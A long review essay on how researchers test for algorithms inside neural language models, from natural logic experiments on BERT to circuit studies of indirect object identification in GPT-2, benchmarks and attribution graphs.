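In the calculus, an experimenter can set the relation between "animal" and "dog" to forward entailment, as if all animals were dogs, and compute what follows. Human annotators can't do this because they judge sentences, and no English sentence uses those words in that relation. The MoNLI experiment needed predictions for about 7.2 million swaps. Many have the same answer as some ordinary sentence pair, so the 2020 draft could compare BERT with itself, but only INFER supplied the correct answer.

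The predictions for every swap came more from writing the theory as a program than from the theory itself, since any program that runs will give them. Without the six entries that Geiger and colleagues added, the published theory would have given some wrong predictions for MQNLI, and working out the entries took training in logic more than in linguistics.

### Rival structures

Once the theory is written as a tree, anyone can make a rival by regrouping its branches. Geiger, Lu and colleagues did this for MQNLI, and the best rival scored almost as well as natural logic. A programmer could have drawn all of these trees without linguistic theory, but linguistics gives reasons to prefer one grouping over another for English.

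The more interesting rival algorithms for MoNLI came from looking at the results. In *Inducing Interpretable Causal Structures in Neural Networks*, a talk to linguists in Geneva, Potts (2022) pointed out that if the tested location captured INFER perfectly, the examples would form one huge cluster instead of several small ones. Potts therefore sketched a longer program. For an example in the first cluster, it computes a variable *lexrel1* and reverses it if "not" is present. For an example in the second, it does the same with a separate variable, *lexrel2*, and so on. Within the clusters, this program gives the same labels as INFER. But because each cluster has its own variable, the program doesn't imply that a vector from one cluster will work in another.

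The slides also show the word pairs in the largest cluster, and these suggest a simpler rival. There are 95 distinct pairs, with the second word broader in 51 and narrower in 44. About half the swaps within the cluster should therefore change the answer, which removes the worry that nearly all of its examples shared one relation. (The pairs use 13 broader words, so the 13 "hyponyms" that Geiger and colleagues counted are evidently the broader words.)

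However, the second word alone is enough to tell which relation holds. It is always the broader word when it is "thing", "insect", "location", "instrument", "object" or "artist", and always the narrower one when it is a word like "terrier", "tequila" or "farmer". If the slides put the premise's word first, as they do for "trees" and "elms", the experimenters swapped the second word's vector. That vector might encode only whether its own word is general or specific, without comparing it to the premise's word.

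Natural logic suggests how to test this, because it needs both words to determine the relation between them. "Dog" is broader than "terrier" but narrower than "animal", so a vector above "dog" in the hypothesis sentence should have opposite effects depending on whether the premise contains "terrier" or "animal". In the largest cluster, "dog" appears only as the first word, so those examples cannot show whether this happens.

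### Control over difficulty

The 2019 MQNLI experiment needed a precise definition of a fair test, and the composition tree provided one. The same definition works for any function built from smaller functions, including arithmetic, so a programmer could have applied it to an invented task. Semantic theory made it possible to build such a test from English quantifiers and negation. The use of English mattered in 2021, when BERT succeeded only if it had been pre-trained on ordinary text.

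A theory of how operators combine does not ensure that a test set has a varied vocabulary. The word lists in Potts's slides show that 152 of the 200 examples in the negated MoNLI test set involve "dog" or "building". BERT's score of 90.0% on new words is therefore mostly evidence about how it handles two families of nouns.

### Why a theory of entailment is not a theory of processing

Natural logic doesn't specify where in a network to look for a relation, whether in layer 3 or layer 9, or in the vector above a noun or the one at the start of the input. It also doesn't predict whether the network will keep the relation in a few neurons or spread it across hundreds. The experimenters answered these questions by searching, and later by learning rotations.

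In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system, which help in understanding these gaps. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

One can check the inference from "every animal breathes" to "some dog breathes" in at least three ways. One can edit the premise a word at a time and join the resulting relations, compare the two sentences phrase by phrase with joint signatures, or give a theorem prover both sentences and the facts that all dogs are animals and that dogs exist. All three methods give the same answer, so they are equivalent at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. A semantic theory is correct if it gets the entailments right, and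 speakers' judgements about entailment cannot show which method they use.

Compositionality constrains what a meaning depends on, but not the process that computes it. The meaning of "tall kid" depends on "tall" and "kid", but a reader or a network could wait until the end of the sentence to combine them, or never store the result in one place.

When Geiger and colleagues treated natural logic as a candidate algorithm, they moved it from the computational level to the algorithmic level. This is legitimate, but it creates a new hypothesis, and the theory's success with English entailments is little evidence for that hypothesis. Likewise, the absence of a variable for the word relation in a network would not be evidence against natural logic as semantics.

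### Learning the symbols from the network

The 2020 workshop where Geiger and colleagues presented MoNLI also included *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019), which uses a method that fixes much less in advance. Soulos and colleagues studied a recurrent network trained on SCAN, an invented language of commands. The network translates commands into actions, such as "jump opposite left" into two left turns and a jump. An encoder compresses the command into a single vector of 100 numbers, and a decoder produces the actions from that vector. The network got 98.47% of the test commands right.

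The method relies on an older proposal by Paul Smolensky, one of the co-authors, about how a vector can hold a structure of symbols. Each symbol is a "filler" that occupies a "role". In the string 337, one possible set of roles is first, second and third position. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. Multiplying each number in f by each number in r gives a grid of numbers, written f ⊗ r, and adding the grids for all the symbols represents the whole string. With a final linear adjustment, the proposed encoding of a command S is

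e(S) = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

In earlier work, researchers had to choose the roles themselves. Soulos and colleagues instead trained a second network, called ROLE, to assign each word one of 50 unlabelled roles, adjusting the roles, the fillers, W and b until the formula closely approximated the encoder's vectors. To test the approximation, they gave the approximate vectors to the decoder and recorded how often it still produced the right actions.

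| Roles | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Learned, with blends of roles allowed | 94.8% |
| Learned, with one role per word | 92.4% |
| Based on neighbouring words | 44.0% |
| Position counted from both ends | 10.7% |
| Position counted from the left | 6.7% |
| The same role for every word | 4.5% |
| Position in a tree | 4.3% |

Positions in a tree, which a linguist might well have tried first, did no better than ignoring structure altogether. The researchers could interpret the learned roles only after examining how ROLE had used them. One role appeared only with "and", and another only in commands containing "after". Most of the rest marked positions within each half of a command. The researchers used these patterns to write rules that predicted ROLE's choices exactly for 98.7% of test commands.

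They also intervened on the network. To change "jump opposite left" into "jump around left", they subtracted the part for "opposite" from the vector and added the part for "around". The decoder usually produced the actions for the new command, even after several such replacements in a row. This resembles an interchange intervention, except that the experimenters built the new part from the formula instead of copying it from another run.

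The approach still depends on a theory of how vectors hold symbols, a question natural logic leaves open, and the researchers learned the symbolic structure from the network. However, the approach doesn't identify the intermediate steps. Soulos and colleagues describe how the finished encoding represents a command, but say they don't know how the network's weights turn the words into that encoding. The formula also doesn't contain anything like a relation between two phrases that the network must compute before it answers.

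Using the same method, Soulos and colleagues found much less structure in networks trained on ordinary language. They tested four sentence encoders, including InferSent, which was trained on NLI. The average squared error for InferSent was 0.000405 with learned roles, 0.000434 with the same role for every word, and 0.000778 with roles based on tree positions. They concluded that they had found no evidence of compositional structure in these encoders. They did not test transformers such as BERT, because ROLE needs a single vector for each sentence.

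### What Potts hoped to gain

In a talk at Amazon in August 2021, Potts gave a practical reason for the work with Geiger and colleagues: however many tests a program passes, the next one may expose another gap. For example, one program for labelling numbers written in words as even or odd stores the answers for "four", "twenty one", "thirty two", "thirty six" and "sixty three", and returns "odd" for everything else. It passes a test made up of those five numbers but fails on "twenty two". A better program uses the last word and has stored answers for "one" to "nine". It gets "twenty two" right but fails on "sixteen".

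Potts's stated goal was to get guarantees about a model's behaviour by analysing its causal structure, and he argued that questions about fairness, bias and reliability are hard to answer without such guarantees. An algorithm from semantics is useful here because people already know how it behaves on new sentences. But the guarantee only covers inputs on which the network matches the algorithm, and in the 2020 experiment those were a few small clusters found after the fact.

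Six months later, Potts's Geneva talk placed the work in a longer history of semantics in language technology. It began with a 1980s program that could name a country bordering the Mediterranean that "borders a country that is bordered by a country" with more people than India, but could not interpret "How far is London from Paris?" Later programs learned to translate sentences into logic, and then came networks shaped like parse trees. Potts argued that deep learning was not a low point for links with linguistics, because modern networks also build context-dependent representations and are meant to interpret complex language. One of his open questions was whether interchange intervention training could work with a causal model that is only approximately right and applies to only some examples.

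### The debate over linguistics and language models

*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) opened a wider argument about what linguistics and language model research offer each other. Futrell and Mahowald first posted the article in January 2025, and the journal version came with 25 commentaries.

Some argue that linguistic structure is a "real pattern", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for an abstraction that allows simple predictions about a complicated system. For example, we can predict that someone who wants coffee will walk to a café, even if no single brain state corresponds to that desire. On this view, natural logic could describe BERT's behaviour well even if no vector in BERT represented the relation between two words.

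Futrell and Mahowald also give a reason to expect some match inside the network. They cite a principle from Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins that hard problems with many constraints have few solutions, so different systems that solve them are likely to resemble one another, while easy problems, such as sorting a list, have many solutions. By this principle, there was little reason to expect INFER in particular, since reversing one relation under "not" is an easy problem. MQNLI imposes more constraints, though far fewer than ordinary language does.

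Philip Resnik, one of the commentators, doubts that the principle applies to language, which he thinks breaks down into very different subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that psycholinguists have overemphasised such divisions. They accept that success at the computational level does not establish convergence, which still needs to be tested.

In their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas argue that formal semanticists wisely leave the meanings of words like "lion" as placeholders so that they can study how meanings combine. This approach makes possible datasets like MQNLI, whose vocabulary is deliberately uninformative. BERT's failure on the negated MoNLI pairs before fine-tuning also supports their point that combination deserves separate study.

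Futrell and Mahowald reply that if formal semantic structure is central to linguistic competence, "it should be recoverable in systems exhibiting such competence". Otherwise, they say, formal semantics would be an interesting formal system but not a theory of language. This demand is hard to reconcile with their own view that a pattern can be real without mapping neatly onto any mechanism. It is reasonable if "recoverable" includes patterns in behaviour, but too strong if it means finding the theory's variables inside the network.

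Jeffrey Heinz and Jonathan Rawski make the sharper criticism that language models depend on linguistics for their tests but have revealed virtually no new phenomena. The natural logic experiments fit this description. The only change to the theory was the six added entries, which the researchers needed for a dataset they built before looking inside any network. The work on filler-gap constructions comes closer to revealing a new phenomenon, because it found that animacy affects transfer between constructions, which standard theories would not predict. Nobody has yet shown that this reflects a fact about human language.

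Mark Dingemanse and Christine Cuskley worry about research that depends on commercial models. They point out that thousands of papers used an OpenAI model that was withdrawn in late 2023, so nobody can repeat those experiments. This is a serious problem for studies that only send prompts to a company's model, but less so for interchange interventions, which require access to a network's internal states and so have mostly used models that anyone can download.

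McCoy (2026), in *Not-So-Strange Love*, argues that networks can embody formal theories as well as theories based on language use. McCoy and colleagues had trained a network on many artificial languages that follow a formal theory of syllable structure. It could then learn a new language of this kind from 100 examples, whereas standard networks needed 20,000. The network could also learn languages that the theory rules out entirely, but it needed much more data. McCoy suggests that one can describe the system as discrete at Marr's computational level and gradual at the algorithmic level. A similar description might suit a network that follows natural logic on most sentences but not all.

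Futrell and Mahowald agree that networks could embody such theories, but say it would be a striking victory for generative linguistics if a learner with few built-in biases arrived unaided at the structures that field proposes. The MQNLI experiments cannot show this, because BERT was given help from the theory. A theorem prover supplied the labels for whole sentences, but BERT learned the hardest split only with extra labels for the relations between phrases, which are the intermediate values of natural logic.

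Raphaël Millière is more optimistic about the method. He argues that language models implement specific algorithms and that causal abstraction can rigorously test whether these are the ones linguists have proposed. Futrell and Mahowald are also interested in such tests but expect less clear answers about which algorithm a model actually uses. The MoNLI results support their caution, because even INFER's perfect score at layer 9 did not show whether that layer represented the relation between two words or just the words themselves.

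## Why circuit research chose simpler tasks

From 2022, many researchers looked for algorithms inside language models without using a semantic theory. They picked a short task that a pretrained model could already do, then searched for the circuit that performs it. One of the most studied tasks is completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

### Mary, John, John

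In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated sentences from 15 templates by filling in random names, places and objects. Every name was a single token, and the second clause always repeated one of the two names.

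A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56, enough to make the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. GPT-2 small scored the right name higher in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

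Three steps are enough to find the answer:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

To see how the model does it, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They paired each sentence with a version containing three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Sue gave a drink to", which has no single right answer. They then ran the model on the original sentence, replacing one head's output at a time with its output from the altered sentence. They called this method path patching. It is an interchange intervention in which the replaced output reaches only certain later components, so they could separate a head's direct effect from its effects through other heads.

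Replacing any of three heads in layers 9 and 10 sharply reduced the logit difference. These heads gave most of their attention to "Mary", and Wang and colleagues guessed that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, versus less than 20% for an average head. They then looked for the earlier heads that direct this attention, and for the heads that feed into those. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

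| Group of heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | Use that record at the second "John" to locate the first |
| Duplicate token heads | Locate the first "John" directly from the second |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover heads | Copy "Mary" to the output |
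| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the usual name movers are missing |

The three-step algorithm leaves out several of these details. For example, the S-inhibition heads carry both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues reversed one signal while keeping the other and found that the position matters more, so the model discards "John" largely by marking a position in the sentence to avoid.

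The algorithm came largely, though not entirely, from the network. Before the paper came out, Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where the team worked, published an appeal for more tasks of this kind. The appeal described the heuristic for IOI as "fill in the name that appeared only once so far". The researchers had a rule that gave the right outputs, and they learned the intermediate steps by tracing attention heads. In the natural logic experiments, those steps came from the theory.

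### How well the circuit explains the model

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on the altered sentences. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference. Every head in the circuit contributed, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original difference.

Wang and colleagues then removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether both lost the same amount of performance. The losses matched when the heads were a random set or a whole group. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart in logit difference, which is 87% of the original value. The model can evidently do the task in ways that the circuit leaves out. For example, when they removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because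 backup heads took over.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer to the model's normal behaviour than the full circuit did, although the removal tests revealed more gaps in the simpler one. Reproducing a behaviour is therefore fairly weak evidence for an explanation, and a looser standard than interchange intervention accuracy. The circuit also covers only attention heads. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer makes the model unable to do the task, but Wang and colleagues left the MLPs' role for later work.

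Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict correctly which examples would cause GPT-2 small to make more mistakes. Suppose John and Mary go to the store, the next sentence mentions that Mary had a good day, and in the last one John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The answer is still "Mary" if the rule is to pick the person who isn't the subject of the last clause. But both names now occur twice, so a rule that discards repeated names would eliminate both. GPT-2 small preferred "John" in 23.4% of such examples, compared with 0.7% of the ordinary ones. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The model also still got most of them right, so it must use more than repetition.

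### Years after 1732

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, applied the same approach to a simpler rule. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should complete the year with a number above 32. On average, GPT-2 small gave valid end years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

For comparison, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to "01", which makes almost any ending valid. They found seven attention heads that carry the start year to the end of the prompt and four MLPs that raise the scores of later years. When the rest of the model received the "01" prompts, this circuit still produced a difference of 72.7 points, about 89% of the original.

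Here too, the experimenters knew the operation in advance and learned from the network which components carry out each part of it. The model's probabilities drop off 15 to 20 years after the start date, so it does not apply a pure "greater than" rule. Hanna and colleagues suggest it has learned how long wars and dynasties usually last. They place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and full mathematical competence.

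### Reasons the researchers gave

Wang and colleagues say they chose IOI because it is linguistically meaningful and an interpretable algorithm can solve it. Redwood's appeal is more specific about what makes a good task:

- It occurs in the model's training text, ideally in a form that a simple text search can find.
- A simple heuristic solves it, ideally one that fits in a short program.
- GPT-2 small already follows that heuristic.

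MoNLI would do well on the second criterion, since INFER is only three lines long, but it would probably fail the other two. Sentence pairs labeled for entailment that differ in one noun are uncommon on the web, and BERT failed on almost all the negated pairs before fine-tuning. MQNLI would do even worse, because its correct procedure is a tree with 14 intermediate variables.

Studying an ability that a model already has avoids the charge of circularity that the MQNLI experiments face. Nobody had trained GPT-2 small on IOI templates, so the experimenters could not have created the circuit through their own training.

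*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives more practical reasons for using IOI. A one-token answer is easy to score, templates let researchers vary one thing at a time, and there are earlier findings to compare with. Each new IOI study adds to those findings. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate interpretability research, still includes both IOI and greater-than among its replication tasks.

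### Reasons one can only infer

A one-token answer probably helps circuit research most because it is a word. Wang and colleagues could translate an attention head's output into scores for words and see that it promotes "Mary". If a component pushes an NLI classifier towards "contradiction", the same translation reveals much less about which relation the component has computed. A one-token answer also lets researchers measure small effects as changes in a logit difference, but an NLI classifier allows this too, because it gives each label a score.

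Researchers can also change one name or number in these prompts without changing their length, so positions match across the two runs. MQNLI has the same advantage because its template has a fixed number of slots.

Circuit research and the MQNLI experiments used models of similar size. Hanna and colleagues chose GPT-2 small, which is about the size of BERT, because it was small enough to test all its components, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The most demanding part of the MQNLI experiments was matching variables to layers. A circuit search avoids this step by scoring each component's importance, regardless of which variable it may carry.

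The partial results of 2020 and 2021 may have discouraged researchers from using semantic algorithms, though neither Wang and colleagues nor Hanna and colleagues give this as a reason. Wang and colleagues do cite the MQNLI paper, in a list of work with similar aims.

The researchers' backgrounds probably mattered more. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities that studied language models largely separately. One developed within natural language processing and often used linguistics. Its workshop, BlackboxNLP, started in 2018, and Geiger and colleagues presented MoNLI there. The other began in computer vision and turned to language models in 2021. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while the work was still on vision, to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight important pixels. Many members of this second community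 came from outside language research, drawn by arguments that AI could threaten human existence, and until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on forums such as LessWrong.

The separation led people to overlook earlier work. One popular guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although Vig et al. and Geiger et al. had both applied it to neural networks in 2020. Someone who entered the field through such guides might never have come across natural logic.

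Saphra and Wiegreffe do not discuss why anyone chose IOI. The divide is also easy to exaggerate. They cite Wang and colleagues as an example of growing interest in linguistics among people connected to the mechanistic community, and Redwood's list of possible tasks included subject-verb agreement, which linguists had been testing in neural networks for years.

### Causal abstraction turns to price tags

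Researchers were already using artificial templates before they moved to simpler tasks. MQNLI was generated from a template, and its sentence "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock" is stranger than the later sentences about Mary and John at the store. Some of the researchers who had tested natural logic also moved to simpler tasks.

*Interpretability at Scale*, by a team that included Geiger, Icard and Potts, studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The prompt told Alpaca to answer "yes" only if a price fell between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca got 85% of the answers right with no extra training. It made too many mistakes when the limits were less than 2.50 or more than 7.50 dollars apart, so the team excluded those cases, explaining that "we need behavior to explain".

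They wrote four candidate algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, then used distributed alignment search to look for each algorithm's variables. The table gives the highest interchange intervention accuracy for each algorithm and the approximate score for a random rotation.

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Best accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
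| Both boundaries | whether it is above the lower limit; whether it is below the upper limit | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint | the midpoint between the limits | 70% | 60% |
| Bracket | the pair of limits | 72% | 60% |

The boundary checks fit far better than the other two. The left-boundary alignment learned on one pair of limits was 95% accurate on another pair. The alignment for both boundaries still reached 83% when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". These transfer tests matter because the same search found alignments with up to 69% accuracy in a model with random weights, and those alignments dropped to 0% on the tests.

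Earlier tests of this kind covered only small models fine-tuned for particular tasks. The team says this was "arguably not an accident", because the number of possible alignments grows exponentially with the size of the model. A simple task made it feasible to try the method on a much larger model. Any programmer could have written the four algorithms, so the team no longer needed semantics to supply them, but they still wrote the algorithms before looking inside the model.

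### What a narrow task can hide

An average over a template can hide failures. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports running GPT-2 small on all 9 million sentences that fit one set of the original templates. The model failed on a noticeable fraction of the names, including "Lisa", even though its average logit difference was high.

A more basic objection is to the assumption that each task has a single mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed examples from two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding, and ran a standard circuit search on the mixture. In entity binding, the model reads, for example, that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, then has to say what box D contains. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no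 better than an empty circuit.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks don't work on each other's examples, yet the search returned a single circuit that works well on both. Nearly all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

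Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants that changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Across three models, only 43 of 136 pairs of variants transferred in both directions. For IOI, 3 of 21 pairs transferred in both directions, 14 in one and 4 in neither. Transfer in one direction is ambiguous, because one mechanism may include the other. Failure in both directions is stronger evidence of separate mechanisms, but it occurred in only 7 pairs overall, and never on the tasks of adding numbers or completing repeated sequences.

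To fix this, they group examples by which connections matter for each one, then search for a circuit in each group. The clique searches on MoNLI and MQNLI had already sorted examples by whether one account covered them, and their low figures are partly due to this stricter approach. A circuit study that reported only an average would have hidden the same variation between examples.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components, such as MLPs, are consistent across inputs but overlap heavily between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from one input to the next. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) criticizes most circuit research for relying on ad hoc interpretations of one task in one model.

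The IOI circuit has also become so well known that an AI system can pass a test of circuit discovery by remembering the published result. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, including numbers for individual heads, but wrongly credits it to Anthropic.

Wang and colleagues defend narrow tasks by comparing them to model organisms in biology. Studying one species closely can reveal things that hold for many others, and they expect the same of studying one behaviour. Some evidence supports this: the syllogism circuit in GPT-2 Medium also works by detecting a repeated term and suppressing it, and Hanna and colleagues found other tasks that use their greater-than circuit. But model organisms are useful because biologists check the findings in other species. Circuit findings need the same checks, since Rai and colleagues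 showed that a circuit may not carry over even to a reworded version of its own task.

### A benchmark that still scores candidate variables

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. One half scores methods for finding circuits, and the other uses interchange interventions to score methods for finding the variables of a candidate algorithm. Mueller and colleagues included IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them so much, and added two kinds of multiple-choice question because those had received less attention. They warn that repeated work on the same tasks can produce improvements that apply only to those tasks.

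No task in the benchmark involves entailment or quantifiers. The candidate algorithms are short procedures that need no linguistic theory. These are the best scores from distributed alignment search for four of their variables:

| Task | Variable | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the colour of an object | position of the right option | 93% | 91% |
| Easy school science questions | position of the right option | 88% | 84% |
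| Facts about cities | continent | 85% | 83% |
| Two-digit addition | whether to carry the one | 35% | 65% |

The last row resembles the situation with natural logic. Carrying the one is a correct procedure taught at school, and it clearly predicts the result of every swap. For 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the procedure carries a one and gives 42. If an experimenter replaces that carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is zero, the answer should become 32. Gemma's scores are no better than chance, and Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success in Llama. They suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that these methods miss. A procedure can evidently be simple, familiar and correct without being the one a network uses, so natural logic's poor fit in some networks need not be due to its complexity.

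The benchmark also tests the IOI circuit as a candidate algorithm. Wang and colleagues had found that the S-inhibition heads carry the repeated name and its position. Mueller and colleagues made these two signals into variables, fitted a formula that predicts the logit difference from them, and searched for each signal inside the heads. The mean squared error was 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 when they swapped the heads' whole outputs. The predictions were typically off by about 1.4 or 1.5, which is a lot when the logit difference on ordinary sentences is about 3.6. Still, researchers can test an algorithm found in a network in much the same way as one that came from a theory.

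In late 2025, BlackboxNLP ran a competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods improved the search for circuits, and that non-linear mappings substantially improved the search for variables. The second result should be read with some caution because a sufficiently flexible mapping can fit almost any algorithm. The benchmark's private test sets give some protection against this. For example, the IOI test set uses names that are not in the public data.

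### Starting from a prompt

Researchers can build Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in March 2025, without a candidate algorithm. The method in *Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's MLPs with a substitute trained to produce similar outputs from more interpretable features. For a chosen prompt, software such as *circuit-tracer* computes each active feature's direct effect on the other features and on the output. A researcher reads the resulting graph, works out what the features represent, and changes some of them to see whether the output changes as expected.

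This lets researchers study behaviour that nobody has a theory for. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. But the substitute only approximates the original model, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the model's steps.

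An attribution graph also covers only one prompt, whereas INFER predicts the result of a swap between any two MoNLI examples. To make similar predictions from graphs, a researcher would have to compare graphs for many prompts, write down an algorithm they share, and test it on new prompts. For natural logic, a researcher could start with a current model that handles negation well and check whether its graphs for "not trees" and "not elms" contain a feature for the relation between the two nouns.

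In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) did without the task as well. They looked for the subgraph of a given size that best reproduces a model's whole output, meaning the probabilities of all possible next tokens. They found that a small subgraph, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the most probable part of that output. This method avoids the bias of choosing an easy task, but it doesn't show what the components in the subgraph compute.
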